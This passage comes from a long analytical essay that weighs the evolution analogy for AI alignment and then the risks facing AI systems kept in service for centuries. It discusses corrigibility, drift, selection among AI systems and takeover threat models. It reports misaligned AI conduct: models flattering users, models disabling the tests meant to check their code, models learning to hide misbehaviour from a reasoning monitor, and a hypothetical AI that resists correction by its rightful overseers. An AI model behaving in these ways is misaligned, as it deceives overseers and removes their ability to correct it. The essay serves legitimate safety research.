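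Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further in 2022. He predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work across many fields but its alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its developers intend) fails to carry over. In a passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Soares wrote that apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and that they could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, yet they still eat and mate for the same reasons, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

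Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their thesis, and "it" is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, built with methods like today's. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrased their case on the day of publication in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). As he reads them, knowing that selection or training formed a mind reveals little about what it will want under other conditions. Hardly anyone could have foreseen the human taste for ice cream or for sex with contraception, for example, or the peacock's taste for giant tails.

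*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain why selection instils proxies. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to pass on its genes would have to understand winter, eating, mating and how they are connected. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain that could do this, whereas a slight urge to bury nuts helped at once. Beavers have a similarly shallow disposition. They plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced.

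The supplement explains human taste in the same way. To want nutrition itself, people would have needed genes for a concept of health, knowledge of how healthy each food is, and a link from that knowledge to desire. Selection could far more easily connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, works in much the same way. It strengthens whatever inside the network improves the score soonest, which may not be what the developer intended. They give the example of language models, which were often rewarded in training for flattering users. The models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, though a developer would have wanted them to praise people only when praise helps.

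### Whether selection had a target

Sotala objects to the first premise that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. He illustrates this with someone who breeds moths for pale wings. Suppose one gene influences colour and comes in a pale and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two pale copies, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder keeps all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene. The population started with 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones, and the next generation receives 5,400 and 2,600:

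fitness of the pale variant = 5,400 / 120 = 45

fitness of the dark variant = 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was choosing pale moths, and the two fitness values only measure how much that choice helped each variant. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. Which moths the birds spare can also change, as it did when pollution darkened the trees.

Selection can even reverse itself without any outside change. Bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote kill their competitors and take over. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. Once the poison is gone, the antidote wastes energy too, so bacteria that stop making it also do better. When none make the antidote, bacteria that make both can take over again.

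Sotala concludes that human desires should be compared with the traits that selection favoured, such as caring for one's children or feeling jealous of a rival. People still have those traits. By analogy, a developer who rewards the same thing throughout training, such as sorting pictures correctly, should get a system that keeps doing it. Sotala therefore considers evolution weak evidence that an AI's alignment will last.

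But the same point about measures and targets applies to AI training. In REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, each step changes the network's weights by this rule:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

The reward is only a multiplier in the update rule, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1. Nothing in the rule gives the network a desire for reward. Reward therefore has much the same role in training as fitness has in selection. By this standard, the maze agent was consistent when it kept going to the corner, but its developers still failed to get an agent that looked for cheese.

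The first premise can therefore be reworded as "selection favoured traits that raised fitness in the ancestral environment", which is enough for the later premises. Sotala's objection does remove the impression that selection pushed towards one unchanging aim for millions of years and still failed to instil it. If selection kept favouring different traits, its record is weaker evidence about a developer with a steady aim. The aims of language model developers are not perfectly steady either, since they train a model first to predict text and later to please human judges or solve problems.

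### Whether humans failed by evolution's standard

Cannell thinks humans are an evolutionary triumph. By his estimate, they have done more than ten thousand times as well as expected for a typical great ape species. If intelligence often made creatures too absorbed in other things to reproduce, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier species that became clever and died out, but he knows of none. He grants that human survival is weaker evidence because people could only exist in a world where their ancestors survived. But that caveat doesn't explain the absence of other species' ruins.

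He also argues that selection has fallbacks. Some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, do seem to pursue descendants deliberately. If the other motives that lead to children failed too often, the genes behind this deliberate pursuit would spread.

Critics who replied to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* object to counting heads, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. One of them imagines a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species. With illustrative numbers, and one parent per offspring for simplicity, let p be the share of the population that carries the gene:

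offspring of a non-carrier = 1 − 0.2p

offspring of a carrier = 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

When half the population carries the gene, carriers leave 0.945 offspring each and non-carriers leave 0.9. The gene's share rises to about 51 per cent while the population shrinks by nearly 8 per cent. Selection keeps spreading the gene until everyone carries it, and the population then shrinks by 16 per cent each generation until it goes extinct.

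Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, which puts pressure on genes like this one. His critics reply that nearly all selection happens within a species. They add that if an extreme result of a search can be declared its goal afterward, no search could ever count as having gone wrong.

The critics are right about how selection works. Cannell can still argue that a developer cares mainly about results, and that the size of the human population is an excellent result, whatever people privately wanted. But most of the growth came from births in societies where reliable contraception was unavailable or uncommon. Fertility is now near or below replacement in much of the world, so the test described in the third premise has only just begun.

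Sotala doubts that contraception broke a link between sex and children. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a baby dies without years of care, and some foraging societies limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Parents also needed a desire to raise children, and most people still have it. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things, and modern conditions have shifted the balance.

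One reply is that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. The same critic points out that a man could father hundreds of children through sperm banks with almost no effort, as some donors have, yet very few men who know this donate. Sotala answers that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured using them. That explains the behaviour, but it is also what the second and third premises claim.

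Soares imagines a different choice, in which someone offers to kill a person and use the same atoms to build something that would spread that person's genes as effectively as possible. A being that cared only about its inclusive fitness would accept, but hardly any human would. Parents would also still love their children if the children somehow exchanged their bodies for silicon ones without genes. People can therefore love their children without caring about fitness, even though loving children and spreading genes usually went together.

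The second premise is hard to deny after that. The third holds for many individuals, including those in the Swedish families who had fewer descendants than they could have, but the human population has not collapsed. So human history contains a clear divergence of goals but, so far, no catastrophe by Cannell's preferred measure.

His optimism about AI also depends on no single AI taking control. There are many humans, and their differences partly cancel out, so a few people with no interest in children hardly affect the species. If a single AI took control, he says, the better comparison would be one medieval person who suddenly ruled the world by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent, and considers the remaining risk of disaster high.

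### Selection shapes genes that build a learner

The fourth premise, that training resembles selection, has drawn the most criticism. Training directly adjusts the network that people will use, whereas natural selection changes only the genes from which each new brain develops, and that brain then learns for itself.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope estimates how many more updates a brain makes than evolution does. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. When it dies, most of what it learned is lost, and selection makes one slight change to the mix of genes. Pope therefore rejects the idea that humans trained on the savannah and now live in "deployment". He treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, with similar starting points and different experiences. People who grow up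 with ice cream learn to want it by eating it. Their situation differs from that of an AI whose behaviour changes after training, when its weights are fixed.

He explains the sudden growth of human abilities in the same way. Before culture, each generation's learning was lost when it died. He calculates that even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers already keep much of what their systems learn, so starting to preserve learning can't give them a comparable jump. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, but for reasons unrelated to human evolution, such as AI systems doing AI research.

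*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, applies this point to goals. A genome has to specify an abstract goal so reliably that every brain it builds will adopt it in any environment, which may be close to impossible. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain it builds has something like 100 trillion connections. Selection's failure at this task is little evidence of whether a developer who can adjust every connection will fail at an easier one. At most it suggests that nobody could produce a well-behaved AI by choosing only the network's layout and learning rules, which no developer is trying to do.

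This objection is right about learned desires, but some of what selection built stays the same from one training run to the next. The inborn liking for sweetness, for example, formed in one environment and now operates in another. It is more like a reward that a developer fixes in advance than like a finished AI.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, agrees in his reply that evolution is not a useful comparison and that learning within one lifetime is a better one. He builds on the better comparison by imagining a designer called Ev, who works on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants humans to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives to guide it. She makes injury painful and sweet food pleasant, tests them on the savannah, and adjusts the design until they do well.

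Ev's choices were all sensible, but the results would astonish her. Her humans satisfy their drive to explore with video games and their taste for sweetness with ice cream, and some use drugs to change the drives themselves. Byrnes's story has a designer with foresight and a learner that learns throughout life, so neither of those differences from natural selection removes the worry. But Ev designs her humans once and then leaves them alone. A developer who kept monitoring an AI could notice similar unintended behavior and change the reward, if the AI still allowed it.

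### What trainers can foresee and test

The philosopher William MacAskill's 2025 review of the book focuses on the advantages developers have over evolution. He argues that evolution was not, in any meaningful sense, aimed at producing creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers do try to make AI systems that behave well in them. Developers can observe a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly inspect the network's inner workings. They can also shape one mind in detail, while selection acted on genomes that varied at random. Finally, they can train against a general desire to gain power or make copies of oneself, which selection tends to favour.

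Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that developers have tools that evolution lacked but doubts that the tools are good enough. He compares an AI to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. Tests of the general's loyalty before that day are poor evidence of what he will do after it, because a coup was not yet worth attempting. Training him before that day to stop thinking about a coup helps only if the lesson lasts afterward.

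The advantages MacAskill describes are real, as the repair of the CoinRun agent showed, but the example of the general shows where testing is weakest. Humans moved from the savannah into an environment where they could do far more, and their desires then diverged from what served their fitness. An AI that gained much more power would undergo a similar change of environment, and developers cannot safely hand over that power to see what happens. They can simulate it, but the AI may recognise the simulation, and some models already mistake real surroundings for a test.

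Another defender of the book thinks MacAskill attacks a claim it does not make. In this defender's view, evolution shows only that a single training run has a complicated effect on what the trained mind wants. Whether developers can find and fix the complications between runs is a separate question, which the book answers with further premises. These are that some complications are hard to detect, some are hard to repair, and some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built another AI. One critic replied that the book, written for the general public, does not distinguish so carefully between one run and the whole process of development. If the defender is right, the strong conclusion depends on the further premises, and evolution provides little evidence for them.

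### Concepts that a desire can attach to

Squirrels and human ancestors could not want fitness because they had no concept of it, and even biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the 1960s. Language models learn from a vast amount of writing about what people want, and they can discuss honesty or kindness in detail before anyone trains them to be assistants. Their developers can therefore base a disposition on a concept the model already has. Sotala makes the related point that, unlike evolution, people could train an AI toward one explicit goal from the beginning.

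Evolution and language model training also differ in their order of events. Humans had their drives long before they could reason about fitness, so it is not surprising that they kept those drives after learning the concept. A language model acquires many of its concepts before much of its training in how to behave. This seriously weakens the comparison with squirrels, whose urges had to work without any understanding.

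But a model that has the concept of what people want also has the concept of what people will approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training data does not clearly distinguish the two. The data may even favour seeking approval. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 training examples the most helpful answer is also the one that judges prefer, and that in the other 10 they prefer a flattering answer. The 990 examples reward both aims equally and the other 10 reward only pleasing the judges, so all the evidence that separates the two aims favours the wrong one. Better judges would reduce such cases, and clever judges could add examples in which flattery loses.

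In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier disputes the expectation that training will produce alien values, though she does not discuss the comparison with evolution. The most advanced systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When they have acted against people's interests, she says, their motives have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter because flattery keeps users coming back. Even "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, behaved like a jealous lover, and developers have since made such hostility very rare.

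Max Harms of MIRI answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He doubts that anyone knows Sydney's motives, or that it had any, because text that reads like jealousy might come from a process very different from a jealous person's mind. His caution here is justified, since the models that reasoned correctly and then chose option A also produced human-sounding text that did not determine what they did. Harms also denies that current techniques have solved the problem, and mentions models that quietly disable the tests meant to check their code.

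Harms also quotes a recent remark in which Yudkowsky states the worry without mentioning squirrels. A learned goal may be roughly right in training but reach its highest value far outside the situations seen there, as happens with over-optimised reward models. If that is the danger, human concepts offer only partial protection, because a system's idea of kindness could be acceptable in ordinary cases and strange in extreme ones.

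The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned in 2025 how much that matters. He argues that an AI can have quite alien motives and still be safe, as long as it follows instructions safely on the inputs that matter and that it actually receives. It does not need to share human values so exactly that people would be happy to see it pursue them without limit. If he is right, an AI might want something other than what its developers trained it for, as the evolutionary argument concludes, and still do its work well and without harm. The disagreement is then about whether the inputs that matter will include the extreme cases Yudkowsky has in mind, which depends partly on how much power people give the system.

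### Whether to drop the comparison

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends giving up the analogy. Broad comparisons may have been reasonable in 2005, when little else was available, but researchers can now observe directly how trained systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. The post compares this to estimating a war's casualties, where the average over past wars is a fair starting point but almost any direct evidence about the war in question outweighs it. It offers no better analogy and says one probably doesn't exist. Similarly, someone who wants to understand how objects move in orbit has to study orbital motion itself, because nothing in daily life is similar enough.

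Some who defend the conclusion are also willing to drop the comparison with evolution. One commenter makes the general point that people cannot tell from a good score how a system achieves it, so they need to study its behaviour in new conditions separately. Bensinger argues at greater length that training for success tends to produce minds with many conflicting drives that happen to balance out in successful behaviour. On this account, current AI systems show signs of such drives, and developers' fixes often suppress a symptom without removing its cause, so a safeguard may fail when a user switches from English to Portuguese.

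These versions are better because researchers can test them. They can train a model in English, switch languages and count how often the safeguard fails. No similar test will settle how to score human evolution. However, the direct evidence comes from systems with today's abilities, so it cannot show what an AI would do with far more power than any system has had. Evolution does offer an example of such a large gain in power, but it is only one example, and it differs from training in all the ways described above.

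### What each conclusion needs

The weak conclusion is that a mind shaped by success in one environment can pursue different ends in another. One case is enough to show this, and the second and third premises supply one. Training has to resemble selection only in choosing among systems by how they perform over a limited range of conditions. The argument doesn't require that selection had a target or that humanity is a failure. Experiments with CoinRun and other systems have now shown the same thing directly, so the comparison with evolution is no longer needed.

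The strong conclusion needs the fourth premise in a much more demanding form. Training must resemble selection in whatever determines how often goals diverge and by how much, and the developers' foresight, tests and use of human concepts must make little difference. A single case could not establish a frequency even if the resemblance were perfect. One simple way to estimate a chance from very few cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely:

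chance that the next case fails = (failures so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

The estimated chance of failure is two thirds if humanity counts as one failure in one case, and one third if it counts as a success, as Cannell proposes. The estimate therefore depends on a disputed judgement about the only case there is. The rule also assumes that an AI is another case of the same kind.

The people in these exchanges are closer to agreeing that AI poses a serious risk than the tone of their disputes suggests. MacAskill has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent and considers a takeover by misaligned AI an enormously important risk. In her reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier says she would accept that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove that current plans will fail, but that their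 arguments show only that the plans might.

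## What changes when the AI serves for centuries

The argument from evolution is about how training gives an AI its dispositions. But even an AI that began with exactly the dispositions its developers intended could go wrong later if the world changed while it was still in service. Humans have lived through such changes too, but nobody could copy their minds, restore earlier versions of them or rewrite them to a specification.

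### Exact copies

People pass on their values by teaching them, and the values change in the process. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik describes marriage vows and corporate bylaws as attempts to hold goals steady. He thinks such attempts often fail, partly because people can't copy themselves exactly or restore their brains to an earlier state. Genes last longer than teachings, but they also mutate.

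An AI's weights are numbers, so operators can copy them exactly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that an institution with human-level AI could preserve such a mind for millions of years with almost no loss. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and overwrite any bit that differs from the majority.

Suppose that each stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between two checks, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip in the same place:

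chance of an error = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000, and it falls to about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and about 3 in 10 million with seven. More efficient codes need less storage for the same protection. Operators can similarly protect calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. All of this assumes errors are independent. A flood that destroys a data centre damages every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart.

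Error correction protects an AI from decay but not from mismatch, because it compares the copies with one another and never with the world. Suppose an AI learned in its training era to recommend an antibiotic that bacteria later came to resist. Error correction would preserve that recommendation for as long as anyone ran it. It would also remove the copying errors that selection acts on. Forethought counts this as an advantage, because nothing like a biological virus could easily evolve among such systems. But error correction would also remove useful errors, comparable to the mutation through which cats lost their taste for sugar.

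Digital storage also makes an AI's goals easier to change deliberately. Tomasik points out that people can edit a computer's goals much faster than evolution can alter a brain, so he expects those goals to drift faster than human values have, unless someone works hard to preserve them.

An AI in use also has to learn, and learning can change its goals even when error correction guarantees that the program runs correctly. Human goals seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, which new experience can shift. If an AI's goals are like that, they could drift in the same way.

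### Asking a stored mind

To counter this drift, Forethought proposes that when a difficult question comes up, operators start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. The copy has had no earlier chance to drift. But the way operators explain the facts could sway it, so they would start many copies, present the evidence in different orders, and let the copies compare their conclusions. If the answer depends on the order, it is unreliable. Operators could also give a less-informed copy an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy has decided. If the less-informed copy objects that the decision breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the extra information may have changed the better-informed copy's values as well as its beliefs.

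Humans have never been able to do this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented long after they died. Forethought considers it more likely than not that an institution using these methods and frequent resets could eliminate almost all internal drift.

A stored mind is still a product of its training era. After two centuries, operators might have to convince it of the date, which some current models already struggle with a year or two after training. A good briefing can correct that kind of misreading, but it is less effective against a misresponse. Suppose the developers trained the AI never to show a patient's records to relatives, and people later came to want families to see them. Every fresh copy might still refuse, whatever order it saw the evidence in, and there might be nobody alive who agreed with it.

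When the world has changed a lot, it is hard to tell whether a change of judgement is drift or a sensible response to new facts. Forethought notes that an institution very afraid of drift could avoid the problem by refusing to consider troublesome ideas, or even by halting technological progress. The old dispositions would then still suit the world, because the institution had kept it from changing. Forethought claims only that this is feasible, and warns that such stability could preserve badly chosen values.

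*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* takes a more hopeful view of old minds in new settings, arguing that a goal can survive an enormous change if its holder "translates" it by working out what it requires in the new surroundings. It gives human values as an example of goals that lasted. One commenter on the post objects that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and would run the future badly by modern standards. Another replies that much of the apparent difference is in how people pursue shared ends, such as safety and happiness. A stored mind would advise a later century well only to the extent that the second commenter is right.

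### How far the AI falls behind

In humans, only inborn dispositions have to wait for selection. If an AI's weights stay fixed, everything that training instilled has to wait for the next training. Let v be the rate at which the surroundings change. Without retraining, the gap between the AI's dispositions and its surroundings is:

gap after t years = v × t

Now suppose the developer retrains the AI every T years, and each version reaches users D years after the collection of its data. The gap is smallest just after a release and largest just before the next one:

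largest gap = v × (T + D)

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 kinds of request well at first, but each year people's needs change and its usual response to two more kinds becomes wrong. If nobody retrains the AI, it handles 600 kinds badly after 300 years. If the developer retrains it every ten years on data that are two years old at release, the number moves between 4 and 24 and is no higher in the third century than in the first. The retrained AI is never more than 12 years behind, whereas a human trait in the earlier model of selection trailed a steadily moving optimum by about forty generations, or some 1,200 years.

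This holds only if the trainers notice each change. Suppose they test 900 of the 1,000 kinds of request, and the changes are spread evenly. The tested kinds never have more than about 22 errors at once. The other 100 kinds together gain one error every five years, so they have 60 after 300 years. By then most of the errors are in the untested kinds, and retraining more often would not reduce those errors.

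A mismatch may also become harder to notice. Tomasik doubts that a human would understand enough to judge an AI's large actions, even if the AI consulted them before each one, because voters already have trouble working out which policies would get them what they want.

Trainers who do check may be using an outdated standard. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. Natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if few individuals have the right behaviour at the start. If all individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, adaptation no longer depends on those rare individuals. If learning is effective enough, adaptation is fastest when agents also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

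The test decides where this search ends up. In their model, one of two conditions occurs in each generation, and only individuals who chose the matching action reproduce. A population grows fastest if it splits between the two actions in proportion to how often each condition occurs. Suppose that the first condition now occurs 80 per cent of the time, but the test still assumes 60 per cent. The search brings the population to a 60:40 split and keeps it there, at a cost in growth per generation of:

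0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

On average, the population is about 9 per cent smaller after each generation than it would be with the right split. Testing more variants only gets it to the wrong split sooner, and its test scores keep improving as it gets there. A stored mind could become an outdated test of this kind. If an institution retrained its AI every month to agree with a judge from 200 years ago, the AI would show almost no drift but have the full 200 years of mismatch.

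Retraining can also damage dispositions that should be kept. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which modifies itself a billion times, without proving each change correct, is certain to go wrong because every change has its own chance of failure. The risk also builds up over far fewer changes. If each retraining has an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining an important disposition, and nobody repairs the damage, the chance that the disposition survives 300 years of yearly retraining is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Retraining every ten years instead raises that chance to about 74 per cent. Frequent retraining therefore keeps the AI up to date but gives its trainers more chances to break something. Because an AI can be copied exactly, they can restore a stored version if they discover the damage.

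### When every copy is the same

Differences among people give selection something to act on, and they also make it less likely that everyone will fail at once. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares variety among AI systems to sowing several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy a whole field.

Suppose a country uses 1,000 AI systems to run its hospitals and power stations, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling a certain emergency. On average, ten will fail. If they fail independently, there is almost no chance that fifty or more will fail. But if they are identical and face the same situation, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will fail and a 1 per cent chance that all will. If a new kind of emergency with the same risk arises every year, the identical systems have about a 95 per cent chance of all failing at once at least once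 in 300 years.

Forethought suggests taking votes among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. This would cancel drift that was effectively random, just as majority voting corrects a flipped digit. It couldn't correct a mistake that every system makes, and the systems would still share whatever their common training had instilled.

Identical copies make a fault easier to fix once someone finds it, because every copy has the same fault and one corrected version can replace them all. Operators who prefer variety could run several systems with different training and have a person review the questions on which they disagree. But those differences would also let selection favour some systems over others.

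### Competition between AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection. They will differ, some kinds will spread more than others, and later systems will resemble earlier ones, if only because companies imitate a rival's successful AI. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever systems get results. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so the first kind should tend to win, even if nobody intends this.

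Hendrycks assumes that many AI systems compete and that people gradually lose control over which ones spread. His example of web browsers shows why the second assumption matters. Chrome replaced Internet Explorer largely because users found the older browser slow and insecure, so selection favoured the traits they wanted. Selection is more likely to favour harmful traits when the people choosing can't see the harm or don't suffer it. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

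Keeping each AI's goals intact would not stop this process. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that AI systems with well-protected values might drift less internally, but that competition would still change which values have influence. Suppose two kinds of AI start out equally common, and one grows 1 per cent a year faster. After 300 years it is about twenty times as common and makes up 95 per cent of the total, even though no individual AI's goals have changed.

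Competition could also favour AI systems that help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population in which helping humans costs an AI a fraction c of the resources it could use to spread. Systems that share weights and hardware sometimes fail together, with probability p in each AI generation, and people then restore the ones that helped them. Helping is therefore a kind of insurance. If people always recognise helpful behaviour and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

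share = p / c − (1 − p) × (self-repair / human repair)

The last fraction compares the AI systems' own capacity to recover with the capacity that people provide. If the result is negative, the share is zero. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the share is 40 per cent for systems that can't repair themselves. It falls to about 20 per cent if their own capacity is a fifth of what people provide, and reaches zero when their capacity is a little over two fifths of it. Human errors also lower the share, from the original 40 per cent to 28 per cent if people judge behaviour correctly only 90 per cent of the time.

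Lo and Zhao assume that AI systems need people and that people reward the systems that are actually helpful, whereas Hendrycks assumes that people lose control. Neither of Lo and Zhao's conditions is certain to last. Checking AI systems takes effort, and everyone benefits from it whether or not they help, so people may stop doing it. Harsh penalties can't reliably replace these checks. When evaluators make mistakes, they severely penalise some helpful systems, and systems that only look helpful can then do better. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

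The decline could be too slow for anyone to notice. In three simulated cases, helpful behaviour stayed at 87 per cent or more on average through the first human generation after human control ended, although it was heading for 20 to 48 per cent. It took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to come close to those levels. An AI population could therefore behave well for a century while selection was already making it worse. Lo and Zhao present their results as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate the quantities involved.

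Both arguments depend on AI systems differing from one another. If a single institution ran identical copies with error correction, selection would have almost no variation to act on, but the institution would be fully exposed to the shared failures that variety prevents.

### Knowing what the training was for

People have learned what natural selection favoured in them, and that knowledge has hardly changed what they want. But learning what something is for can change how a person behaves if they already care about that purpose. Someone who takes a medicine to get well will stop when a doctor explains that it no longer works, while someone who has come to crave it may not.

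An AI could learn a lot about its own training, because developers write about it and can describe it in the AI's instructions. The agent described earlier kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Knowing what shields were for would have stopped it if it had wanted apples, but not if it had come to want the shields themselves. Both versions would have behaved the same way while there were still monsters.

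This gives trainers a reason to teach the purpose behind a rule as well as the rule. Forethought distinguishes an AI that shares most of an institution's goals from one that intends to do whatever a central authority wants. The second doesn't need to know in advance how the goals apply in every case, because it would want to ask about unfamiliar ones. Over centuries this is a considerable advantage, since the answer can draw on what people know and want at the time. A commenter on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* similarly argues that an ordinary optimiser carries the definition of its goal inside it, whereas a corrigible agent gets the information that defines its goal from its environment. The corrigible agent can never have all of that information, so it always acts with some uncertainty about what it should be doing.

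However, an AI that cares about purposes is harder to predict, and it may decide that a safety rule is obsolete when it is still needed. An AI that knows the purpose but doesn't care about it could use that knowledge to give trainers the answers they hope for. Asking an AI what it cares about would not establish whether it cares about the purpose, just as asking models for the year did not reveal that their verb tenses still fit an earlier year.

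### Credentials after two centuries

An outdated disposition can be corrected through individual learning, selection or outside intervention. An AI with fixed weights and identical copies can be corrected only from outside, and only while it allows this or can't prevent it. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, therefore matters more than any other, because without it engineers may be unable to retrain the rest once they go out of date. Human evolution is no guide here, because natural selection never needed an organism's cooperation to change its descendants.

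Suppose developers train an AI to accept correction from anyone who holds a valid secret digital key, which a public agency issues to its safety engineers. Throughout training, the key holders are also the people responsible for the AI, so "defer to those responsible" and "defer to whoever has a key" earn the same reward, as "reach the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. Over the next two centuries, there are several ways the key holders could stop being the people responsible for the AI.

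Criminals might learn to forge the keys, causing a misreading that better keys could prevent. Or the government might sell the agency, and the keys would pass lawfully to a company that isn't accountable to anyone the AI affects. Obeying the key holders would then be a misresponse, which better keys would not prevent. In the worst case, the agency might close without passing its keys on. The people now responsible for the AI would have no credentials, so it would resist their repairs as it would an intruder's. They could fix this by changing whom the AI obeys, but the AI would refuse that correction too.

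Small risks add up over centuries. If the keys pass to new holders every four years, there are 50 handovers in two centuries. If each handover has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving the keys to the wrong people, and nobody reverses it, the chance that the right people still hold them at the end is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If auditors catch and reverse nine out of ten bad handovers, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. But auditors can do this only if someone other than the current holder can replace the keys, which also makes the AI easier to steal.

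Developers could instead train the AI to defer to the people responsible and to treat the keys only as evidence of who those people are. The AI might then notice if the wrong people had the keys. But it would have to judge who was rightly in charge, which people have fought civil wars over, and people would have little control over an AI that chose its own overseers. A stored mind could explain whom the developers originally meant, though this might not help if the agency and the country no longer existed. A more modest precaution is for each new group of engineers to make and reverse a harmless correction soon after taking over, while their predecessors are still there to help if the AI refuses.

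### Whether corrigibility repairs itself

Some researchers think corrigibility is easier to maintain than these difficulties suggest. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it should help improve it. Max Harms similarly expects an almost corrigible AI to help people make it fully corrigible. On this view there is a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which repeated correction leads to the right disposition.

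This argument covers only some of the flaws in the credentials example. An AI that half understands what its engineers want would help them correct it. But if it mistakes other people for its overseers, it will help them instead, and repeated correction will make it obey them more faithfully.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* raises a broader objection. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders find and fix leaks and poor steering on the lake. The ship then passes every test there but may still be too weak for the ocean. To find the remaining faults, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers lack such a theory, and when they train against bad behaviour, they can't tell whether they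 removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the tests.

A corrigible AI would be willing to help, but the post argues that, like its developers, it can only guess how it will behave under conditions it has not faced. Similarly, people don't know which of their habits they will reject until they examine those habits.

One commenter asks why the AI couldn't notice and report a problem as it begins. The post's author accepts that this could sometimes happen. For example, an AI that defers because its overseer knows more might notice that gap in knowledge shrinking and say so. But the author thinks most such changes would be quick, as when a person examines a habit and immediately stops endorsing it. Another commenter replies that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with suspicions along the way. If an AI lost its corrigibility that gradually, its developers would have time to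 act.

The author considers the test-and-repair approach almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining flaws that would escape every test, a method the author admits is hard to use without bias, and it concerns an AI that becomes much more capable and redesigns itself. Slow social change is a milder case because conditions get only a little worse each decade, and engineers can repair new faults as they appear. The objection is much stronger for a change that does all its damage between two repairs, such as a sudden large gain in the AI's power, and for a fault that prevents engineers from correcting the AI. Lapsed credentials would be such a fault, so the test engineers run most often should be whether the AI still accepts correction.

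### Which features of the human case apply

Human experience is a guide to some features of long service but not others, and for several features this depends on how people run the AI.

| Feature of the human case | Does it apply to the AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
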